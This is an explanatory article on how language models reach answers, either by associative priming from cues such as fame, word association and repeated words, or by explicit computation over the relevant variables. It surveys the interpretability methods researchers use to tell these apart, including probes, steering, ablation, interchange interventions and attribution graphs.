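# Associative priming and explicit computation in language model decisions

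## Two ways a language model can reach an answer

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by predicting text one small piece at a time. If asked "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", a model could correctly answer "the Nile", which is roughly 6,650 km long compared with about 2,850 km for the Danube. It could reach that answer in several ways. The name "Nile" often occurs near the word "longest", so a question about length may make the model more likely to produce it. The model may also choose the Nile because it is the more famous river, or because it comes second in the question, as models tend to choose options partly by their position. Or the model may have learned a length for each river in training and compared the two.

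Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, put questions of this kind to ten models and devised a separate measure for each route. They measured fame with a ranking based on page views. They measured association with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when words appear in similar contexts. They checked whether a river's name lay nearer to words like "longest" and "largest" or to words like "shortest" and "smallest". They asked every question with the rivers in both orders. To find out what lengths a model had stored, they asked it for each river's length in a separate prompt (the text that a model receives).

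In associative priming, words or topics in the prompt make related answers more likely, whether or not those words or topics are relevant to the question. In explicit computation, the model represents the variables that settle the question and combines them by a rule, and this computation causes the answer. For the two rivers, the variables are their lengths, and the rule is to pick the larger.

A model that represents both rivers' lengths but chooses by fame is not using explicit computation, because the lengths don't affect its answer. A model that follows a definite rule, such as adding up points for fame and position, doesn't qualify either if none of the points represent a length. Changing the question to "Which river is shorter?" distinguishes a comparison of lengths, which now gives the Danube, from a preference for the more famous river, which still gives the Nile.

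### Inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to them. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write a standard layer as

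$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors after the attention part has added its output to them. The attention part consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. For example, one head might copy information about the Nile to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and seems to do much of the fact retrieval.

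At the last position the network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

One run from the text so far to these probabilities is a forward pass.

Researchers often measure how strongly a model prefers one answer to another with the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "Nile" gets a probability of 0.6 and "Danube" 0.3, the log-odds in favour of the Nile are ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means the model prefers the Danube. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, $z_{\text{Nile}} - z_{\text{Danube}}$. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the derivation.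 River names can take more than one token, which complicates the measurement. One solution is to have the model answer with a label, A or B, and compare the labels' probabilities, as *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) does.

Log-odds have two advantages over probabilities. They show changes near the ends of the scale, where a probability hardly moves. If only two answers are possible, raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 takes the favoured answer from 50% to 73%, while the same increase from 4 to 5 takes it from 98.2% to 99.3%. Log-odds also suit the way the network is built. Each component adds its output to a running total, and logits depend on that total in a nearly linear way, so a component can add a fixed amount to the log-odds much more easily than to a probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes this argument, and also points out that a logit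 difference registers partial effects too weak to change which answer ranks first, which an experiment that counted only right and wrong answers would miss.

### Two meanings of "explicit"

When a model has to answer with only a name, it gets one forward pass before the first token of the answer. It has to compare any lengths within that pass, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. A model can instead write out its reasoning first, which is also called chain of thought. It adds each token it produces to the text and reads the longer text on the next pass. Once it has written "the Nile is about 6,650 km long", attention heads can copy the figure from the text, so the model doesn't have to do everything in a single pass.

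Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning, call reasoning "explicit" when the model writes out its steps and "implicit" when the steps stay in the activations. That usage is common and sensible, but in "explicit computation" the word describes what the model does with the relevant variables, wherever the steps appear. A model that compares two stored lengths in its activations and answers with one word is computing explicitly, although Pan and colleagues would call its reasoning implicit.

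Conversely, a model may write down two lengths and compare them after something else has already determined its choice. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The presence of numbers in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model used them to choose its answer.

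### Between association and computation

Priming and explicit computation are the ends of a range, and direct recall is one of many cases between them. A model may have stored the statement that the Nile is the longest river in the world (the traditional view, though some geographers now favour the Amazon). It can then answer the question about the Danube without using the length of either river. The stored statement is relevant to the question, unlike fame, but the model has hardly computed anything. Recall of ready-made comparisons cannot explain much of what Lehmann and colleagues observed, however, because they drew their pairs at random from large sets, and most of the pairs are probably not compared anywhere on the web.

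Heuristics also fall between associative priming and explicit computation. A heuristic is a partial rule based on one or a few cues. A cue is any feature of the input that shifts the model's answer, whether or not it is relevant. For example, "the more famous river is the longer one" is a heuristic that is often right. A model's judgment of fame probably depends on how often something appeared in its training text, since *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) links popularity judgments to that frequency.

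Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, draw similar distinctions for single facts. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. To collect clear cases of the name heuristic, they invented people, whose birthplaces no model can have memorised. They kept the answers that stayed the same across at least five rewordings of the question, and treated real-name answers that changed as guesses. Inside the models, exact recall depended heavily on MLPs in the middle layers, whereas guesses and heuristics depended on late MLPs at the final token.

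A model can also weigh several cues against each other. In a simple version, the log-odds for one river are a sum:

$$\text{log-odds} = w_1 \cdot \text{fame} + w_2 \cdot \text{association} + w_3 \cdot \text{order} + w_4 \cdot \text{length}$$

Each cue counts as +1 if it favours that river and −1 if it favours the other, and each weight $w$ sets how strongly the cue counts. A model's position on the range depends on how much of the total comes from the length term. Real networks may not add up cues this neatly, and their representation of length might be crude, such as a distinction between long and very long rivers with no figure in kilometres.

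Some researchers doubt that the two ends are as far apart as people assume. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested human participants and 25 language models on everyday reasoning. They object to treating a model's haphazard errors as proof of mere pattern matching, which assumes that people reason from principled, abstract models of the world. They argue instead that people and language models share reasoning mechanisms.

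A model can also use several routes at once to reach one answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how a model with 2.8 billion parameters completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attended to the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to "country of" and raised the scores of Italy, Spain and other countries, largely regardless of the subject. Italy scored highest because both groups raised it, though most of the individual mechanisms could not have produced the answer alone. The heads that attend to the subject also raise some irrelevant words. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This looks a lot like priming, and it happens in the same forward pass as the retrieval of a fact.

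Other studies have found similar mixtures. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it used a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut to "Austin" at the same time. Wang (2026), in *Priors Persist Through Suppression*, gave models a rule that "doctor" means "forest" and found that the usual association with "hospital" stayed active while the rule counteracted it. So evidence for one route is not evidence against the others. Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified mechanism may be one of several that produce the behaviour together.

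### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Even a high score on river questions does not show that a model is comparing lengths, because the other methods often give the same answer. In the river pairs that Lehmann and colleagues used, the more famous river was longer 61% of the time, and the river more strongly associated with length was longer 54% of the time.

Suppose one model, asked which of two rivers is longer, always picks the more famous one and scores 61%. A second model knows and compares the lengths for 22% of the pairs and guesses at random on the other 78%. It gets all of the 22% and half of the 78% right, so it also scores 61%. The two models differ on the pairs in which the less famous river is longer. The first model gets all of these wrong, while the second still scores about 61%, assuming that the lengths it knows are spread evenly over the pairs. A much higher overall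 score, such as 95%, would rule out fame as the only route, but the model could still be using a mixture of recalled facts and well-chosen cues.

The same problem has affected research on factual recall. Several studies of how GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, retrieves facts used a set of 1,209 questions that it answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on heuristics. Another check flagged 365 as concerning subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact (the two groups may overlap). A study that averages over all 1,209 and calls the result "recall" is therefore mixing recall with other ways of reaching an answer.

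The two routes give different answers on conflict items, which are questions where an associated cue favours one answer and the relevant variables favour another. For example, the Mystic River is 113 km long and the Bega River is 256 km long, but the Mystic is more strongly associated with length by the word-vector measure of Lehmann and colleagues. When asked which river is longer, a model that correctly compares the lengths picks the Bega, while one that relies on association picks the Mystic.

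A cue that works in one subject can also fail badly in another. Fame is a mildly useful guide to which of two rivers is bigger, but the more famous of two chemical elements has the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the well-known ones. Testing a model only on rivers would not reveal this failure.

Older lines of research bear on the same question. Researchers studying shortcut learning examine when a model picks up a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training, instead of what makes the answer right. Others study faithfulness, which is whether a stated explanation reports what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning frequently fails to do this. In psychology, dual-process theory holds that people think in two ways, one fast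 and associative, the other slow and deliberate. *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) reports a possible parallel within a single forward pass, where models at first favour a wrong answer on questions that would leave people undecided.

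## How experiments tell association from computation

Suppose a model has to answer "Which is heavier, 6 kg of popcorn or 4 kg of iron?" with one word. The prompt states both weights, so the model doesn't have to recall them. The correct answer is popcorn, because 6 is more than 4. But people write about iron as heavy and popcorn as light, so association favours iron, which makes the question a conflict item. Researchers can study such a question by changing the wording and recording the answers, or by reading or altering the model's activations.

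### Changing the question

A useful test includes many questions on which association and the weights favor different options, and others on which they favor the same one. It presents the conflicting questions with the options in both orders, because models also tend to choose options by their position. If accuracy is 95% when association and the weights agree and 60% when they conflict, association probably affects some of the answers.

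Minimal pairs, which are two questions that differ in a single respect, are more specific. Changing 6 kg to 2 kg makes iron the correct answer and changes nothing else in the question. A model that relies only on the materials gives the same answer both times. If the log-odds in favour of popcorn are 1.1 with 6 kg and −1.9 with 2 kg, changing the weight has shifted them by 3. A second kind of pair changes only the associated cue, for example by replacing iron with wool. The correct answer stays the same, so any shift comes from the material. The options should have labels such as A and B so that the test doesn't compare the probabilities of different words.

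A minimal pair shows that the number affects the answer, but not that the model compares weights, because the model might be picking the option with the larger numeral. To separate these two rules, a researcher could ask about "6 kg of popcorn or 4,000 g of iron", where the lighter item has the larger numeral. Each pair can rule out only the rules that predict a different answer from weight comparison.

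A surrogate model tests several rules at once. It is a simple formula, usually a regression like the sum of weighted cues in the previous section, that predicts the language model's log-odds from candidate cues. For the popcorn question, these might be the difference in weight, the associations of the materials and the order of the options. The researcher fits the formula to some questions and tests it on others, using

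$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \hat{m}_i)^2}{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the model's log-odds on question $i$, $\hat{m}_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{m}$ is the average. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. Using held-out questions prevents a surrogate with many cues from winning just by fitting noise.

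Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, fitted surrogates to 20,000 questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and tested them on 5,000 more. For one model, a surrogate based on the true ratio of the two quantities (on a log scale) had an $R^2$ of 0.69 over all the questions, but only 0.02 when the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. On those close questions, a surrogate that used only which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit reached 0.76. The overall score alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model compares the quantities correctly. Some of the drop to 0.02 is unavoidable, since the true ratio hardly varies among near-ties, so the second surrogate's success on the same questions is much stronger evidence that the model relies on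 the numeral and unit separately.

Surrogates can rank only the cues that researchers thought to include, and they can't separate cues that always occur together. If the heavier item in every question were also made of the denser material, a regression couldn't show whether weight or density mattered.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For the popcorn question, they would record the activations at the last token for thousands of similar questions, label each question by whether the first item is heavier, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

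In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in "5.7 × 10² or 580". In seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, probes identified the larger number 93–99% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. Mistral-7B scored exactly 50% because it almost always named the second number, while a probe on its activations scored 96%. The prompts differed slightly, in that the models saw a worked example before answering and the probes read activations from a prompt without one. This may explain some of the gap, as Mistral-7B seemed to be imitating the example. Still, the probe's success did not show how the model chose its answer.

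A probe can also do some of the computation itself. If the activations contain both items' weights, a linear classifier can find the heavier item by subtracting one weight from the other, even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues compared a probe for which number was larger with probes that estimated each number's size. In four of the seven models, the direct probe did much better on close pairs than the size probes, which suggests that those models had already made the comparison. Researchers can also check whether a probe has learned the task by itself, for example with the selectivity scores described in the section on shortcut learning.

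### Steering and ablation

To find out whether information affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations. In steering, they add a vector. A common recipe takes the difference between two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $A$ is a set of questions in which the first item is heavier, $B$ is a set in which the second is heavier, $h$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token position, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding $v$ raises the log-odds for the first item and subtracting it lowers them, then $v$ has some influence on the choice.

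It is less clear what $v$ represents, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. The first item is also the correct answer throughout $A$, so $v$ might just represent "answer with the first option" rather than "the first item is heavier". Asking "Which is lighter?" helps to separate these possibilities, because $v$ should now favour the second item if it represents "the first item is heavier", but should still favour the first if it promotes the first option.

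A strong steering vector can also damage the model generally. It may push the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, changing answers for reasons unrelated to weight. Such damage could produce a drop from 90% to 50% correct. Good controls include a random vector of the same length and a set of unrelated questions, on which the steered model should do about as well as before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a successful steering vector a "control handle". It shifts the output, but it may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

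Ablation means removing a component to see what depends on it. To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, or with its average output over many questions, which disturbs the later layers less. Suppose one head copies information about the "6" to the end of the popcorn question. If ablating it changes the log-odds for popcorn from 1.1 to −0.8, the correct answer depended on that head. As with steering, researchers also need to test unrelated questions as a control, because the head may do a general job such as tracking sentence structure.

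A negative result from ablation is hard to interpret, because other heads may carry the same information. In the opposite experiment, researchers restore a component's normal activations in a disrupted run and see whether the right answer comes back. This tests whether the component is sufficient, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both, and point out that even a component that passes the sufficiency test may have equally good alternatives elsewhere in the network.

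### Swapping one variable at a time

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations for one input, the base, with the same part from another input, the source. The new values come from a real question, so they are less likely to be abnormal than those produced by steering. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the technique is also called activation patching or resampling ablation. They argue that a system implements a computation when interventions on its parts have the same effects as the matching interventions on the computation's variables.

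Suppose the base is the popcorn question, the source is "Which is heavier, 3 kg of sand or 1 kg of glass?", and the hypothesis is that some part of the activations holds the weight of the first item. After that part is swapped, the model should compare 3 kg with 4 kg and answer "iron". If the part held only the conclusion "the first item is heavier", the answer would still be "popcorn", because the first item is heavier in both questions. The test therefore distinguishes a weight from a finished comparison, which a change in accuracy alone could not do.

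The difficult part is finding what to swap, because networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that has two hidden neurons and outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, so swapping a single neuron gives the wrong result. Rotating the pair of values by 20 degrees puts each input on its own axis, and then the swaps work perfectly. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such a rotation for larger networks:

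1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model. For the popcorn question it has two variables, the first weight and the second weight, and a rule that picks the larger.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. Multiply the activation vector there by a matrix $R$ that rotates it without changing its length, and assign some of the rotated coordinates to the first weight.
3. Run the model on a base and a source. Replace the assigned coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the forward pass continue from

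$$h^* = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

where $P_1$ keeps the assigned coordinates and $P_0$ keeps the others.

4. Compare the model's answer with the answer that the hypothesis predicts for the swap. Adjust $R$ in small steps to reduce the mismatch, leaving the language model itself unchanged.
5. Test the final $R$ on new pairs.

The resulting score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 on every variable would mean that every swap has the same effect on the network as on the hypothesis.

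The chance level depends on the test pairs, because a swap that does nothing still counts as correct whenever the answer should stay the same. Sasaki and colleagues designed half of their swaps to change the answer, so chance was 0.5, and random rotations scored about that. If only a fifth of the swaps should change the answer, a swap that does nothing scores 0.8. Some studies count a swap as correct only if it produces one exact new answer, which makes even low scores informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this with the carried digit in written addition, and the learned swaps succeeded on 1.6% of new problems for one version of a model and 12.5% for another. But a failed search is only weak evidence that a variable is absent, because the search itself may be at fault, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) warn in *Interpretability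 at Scale*.

High scores can also mislead, especially if nobody has tested a rival rule. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lay between two bounds, and tested four rules that would each solve the task perfectly. The two rules that check the price against one or both bounds reached an IIA of about 0.85, as high as the model's accuracy on the task. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit, peaked at around 0.72, where chance was about 0.60. If the researchers had tested only the midpoint rule, 0.72 might have looked like moderately good support for it.

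An intermediate score can also come from a heuristic that is right on some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small model to work out whether "A and B, or C" is true. One place in the network had an IIA of 0.78 for the final answer, but it tracked only C, which settles the answer whenever A and B are not both true. They found this by sorting the inputs into groups within which the swaps nearly always worked, then checking what each group's inputs had in common. The same analysis could show that a supposed comparison of weights works only when one item is many times heavier.

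Even a perfect IIA score may not show which variable a model stores. In the 2023 study, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found an IIA of 100% for a variable representing the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". Further analysis showed that those activations stored the identities of the two words separately rather than their relation. In the popcorn question, the equivalent would be storing "6 and 4" rather than "the first is heavier".

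The method must also limit how it transforms the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Some philosophers raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that under loose enough criteria almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Allowing only rotations is much more restrictive, but the score then depends on the assumption that the model stores its variables in a form that a rotation can separate.

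### Tracing a path through the network

Interchange interventions require a hypothesis to test, and attribution graphs can suggest one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic's researchers used to find the two-step route through Texas that a model takes to answer the question about Dallas.

The first step is to train a replacement for the model's MLPs, which are hard to interpret because each neuron responds to many unrelated things. The replacement consists of millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". The model with its MLPs swapped for these features is called the replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts left out the easiest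 predictions, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the correction terms (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ shows how much $s$ directly adds to $t$, which equals the activation of $s$ times the weight of the connection. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

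A graph for the popcorn question might contain one path from "iron" through features for heavy materials to the output "iron", and another from "6" and "4" through a feature for "the first is larger" to the output "popcorn". Each path is a hypothesis about the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that a path explains the original model only if the two models work in the same way, which matching outputs can't establish.

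Researchers can check an attribution graph by changing its features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a prompt that the model completes with "DAG", the acronym for "Digital Analytics Group". When they suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features that promote words starting with "DA" became weaker, as the graph predicted. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. The predictions were good over one or two layers and much worse over many. The researchers also tended to change several features at once and to report the layers where the effect was largest, so these checks support the outline of a path better than its details.

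Error nodes are one source of gaps, since nothing in the graph explains them. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for the method, reports that in two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 80% of the influence from prompt to output passes through features.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a more serious gap for questions about comparison, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt, but it contained nothing about how the model had picked out 1945. If a model answers the popcorn question by directing attention to the heavier item, its graph could show little more than the word "popcorn" being copied, and a reader might mistake a real comparison for something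 much simpler.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues organise these problems using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung concerns association, or whether A and B go together. The second concerns intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The third concerns counterfactuals, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

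A probe that identifies the heavier item gives evidence on the lowest rung of the causal ladder. Steering, ablation and interchange interventions give evidence on the second rung because they show the effect of changing the activations. Minimal pairs also give evidence on the second rung, but they change the prompt, so they support the claim that the stated weight affects the answer, not a claim about any part of the network. The claim "the model answered 'popcorn' because this head copied the 6" belongs on the third rung because it is about a single case.

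A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a single change, but the third rung is still a problem because it is hard to decide what to hold fixed. If other heads take over when one is removed, the answer may stay the same even though the removed head produced it in the normal run.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Many used words such as "encodes", which some readers take to mean only that a probe can find the information and others take to mean that the model uses it. They attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. Their count depends on how they assigned such words to rungs.

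The evidence needed also depends on the route. The best evidence for associative priming is that changing a word irrelevant to the question shifts the answer, and that blocking the information from that word removes the shift. If the model recalls the answer directly, replacing the activations for the question's subject with those for another subject should produce the other subject's stored answer. If it recalls the answer in several steps, replacing only the intermediate item should change the answer. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing its representation of Texas with that of California should produce Sacramento.

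If the model relies on weighted cues, a surrogate should predict its mistakes on new conflict items better than the correct rule does, and changing each cue inside the model should shift the log-odds by about the amount the surrogate assigns to that cue. If the model compares values, its answer should change close to 4 kg as a researcher varies the popcorn's weight, and the same test should work with other materials and units. The choice should also reverse when the question asks for the lighter item, and rival rules, such as picking the larger numeral, should score clearly worse on the same swaps.

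Testing whether a model uses its written reasoning requires changing the text. If the model has written "the popcorn weighs 6 kg", a researcher can replace the 6 with a 2 and have the model continue. If it then answers "iron", it used the written figure, provided that the altered text is its only source for the weight. If the original question is still in the context, the model may revert to 6 kg, so an unchanged answer would not prove that the written reasoning had no effect.

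## How words in the prompt pull the answer towards related words

People recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, an effect psychologists call semantic priming. In 1971, the psychologists David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people two strings of letters and asked whether both were real words. People answered faster for related pairs such as "bread" and "butter" than for unrelated pairs such as "bread" and "doctor". In 1975, Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed an influential explanation in which memory is a network of linked concepts, and activating one concept partly activates its neighbours. This spreading activation weakens with distance and fades with time.

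In a language model, associative priming changes the probabilities of answers, not the speed of processing, since a forward pass does the same amount of computation whichever words it processes. There is also no obvious reason for the effect to fade after a few words, because attention heads can copy from much earlier tokens.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, compared people and models directly, using repeated words instead of related ones. Fifteen models and 40 people sorted words as "living" or "nonliving", and each word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. People's average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 5 to 7 regardless of the gap. Models with further training to follow instructions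 mostly gained less, and their gains tended to fade as the gap grew, as in people. The base models' input also included their earlier answers. When Ren and Wang blanked out those answers but kept the repeated words, only about 15% of the gain remained, so most of it probably came from reusing an answer.

Grammar can be primed too. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) found that after a sentence like "A woman gave a toy to a man", models more often completed the next sentence with the same construction, especially if the two sentences shared a noun.

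### Semantic leakage

Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage, because the meaning of "yellow" leaks into an answer about something else. Even the literal meaning of an idiom can leak. One prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking and stayed at home the next day because of an injury, and GPT-4o filled in that she had hurt her ankle.

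The researchers wrote 109 prompts, each containing a concept such as "yellow", and paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out, such as "He works as a". They then measured whether the concept was closer in meaning to the model's answer to the test prompt or to its answer to the control. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all $N$ pairs, as a percentage:

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test answer is closer} \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equally close} \\ 0 & \text{if the control answer is closer} \end{cases}$$

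A model with no leakage should have a Leak-Rate of about 50%, because random variation would bring each answer closer equally often. All 13 models scored above that on each of three automatic measures of similarity, with scores ranging from 61% to 86%. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared the answers. For the largest Llama 3 model tested, their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, below the automatic scores of 71–77%.

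A Leak-Rate of 75% can mean that only half of the answers leaked, because if the other half split evenly by chance, the score would be 50 + 25 = 75%. The researchers also chose concepts with strong associations, so the scores don't measure how often leakage happens in ordinary use.

Leakage doesn't require the model to build a profile of one person, such as by guessing what sort of person likes yellow. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by attaching the concept to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still had Leak-Rates well above 50%, and four of them leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. A more general kind of inference could still contribute. Writers rarely mention koalas for no reason, so a model trained on their text may have learned to expect the next sentence to relate to koalas,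 whoever it is about.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with gender stereotypes. Using 124 concepts that people associate with men or women, they asked for a person's likely gender after sentences where the person was directly involved with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store") or the concept was merely present ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). When a concept associated with women was merely present, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% in the control prompts to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, mere presence shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as direct involvement did. In four base models, mere presence raised the log-odds of the stereotyped word, such as "She" over "He", by 0.66 on average, nearly doubling its odds.

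### Words that have already appeared

A language model is more likely to output a word that has appeared in the prompt, even if the word is unrelated to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short context before factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The context could be a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word such as "Promotion". All three kinds of context made the word they contained more probable, in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models. These words typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

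Meaning affects the size of the increase. False statements such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of the word they supplied more than true ones did. A related context can also help the model. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but it favoured Spanish after a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia. That sentence probably made it clearer that the question was about languages. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) describes a similar process behind some wrong answers, in which the model narrows the answer to a class, such as languages, and competing circuits then affect which member of the class it picks.

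To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues searched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at once:

1. Give each head a switch that can set its output to zero.
2. Treat each switch as a probability of being on or off, so that training can adjust it in small steps.
3. Adjust the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting word, with a penalty for every head turned off. In simplified form, the search minimises

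$$(z_{\text{distracting}} - z_{\text{correct}}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of heads turned off})$$

where $z$ is a logit and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

4. Test the chosen heads on facts left out of the search.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Turning them off removed most of the distracting word's advantage:

| | Without context | With distracting context |
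|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's lead in log-odds, normal model | 10.76 | 7.69 |
| Correct answer's lead in log-odds, 36 heads off | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distracting word's average rank, normal model | 1,757 | 38 |
| Distracting word's average rank, 36 heads off | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the heads turned off, the correct answer's lead was larger than in the normal model with no distraction. The ablation therefore did more than undo the effect of the context, which isn't surprising, since the search rewarded a large lead. Accuracy on the control tasks (arithmetic, spelling correction and translation) fell by at most three percentage points, so the heads were not essential to those tasks.

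Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this work to whole sentences and tested 26 models. For example, they put "Paris is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to answer with the sentence about Paris. Across the six models in which they searched for attention heads, the average log-probability per token rose by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely on average.

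The researchers searched for heads separately on 16 kinds of fact, called relations, such as the country a city is in. They then kept the heads that at least half of the searches had selected. This shared set contained 2–4% of each model's heads, and turning it off reduced the increase from 2.02 to 1.11. Turning off the sets chosen for individual relations almost eliminated the increase, but it also lowered accuracy on questions without any context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared set.

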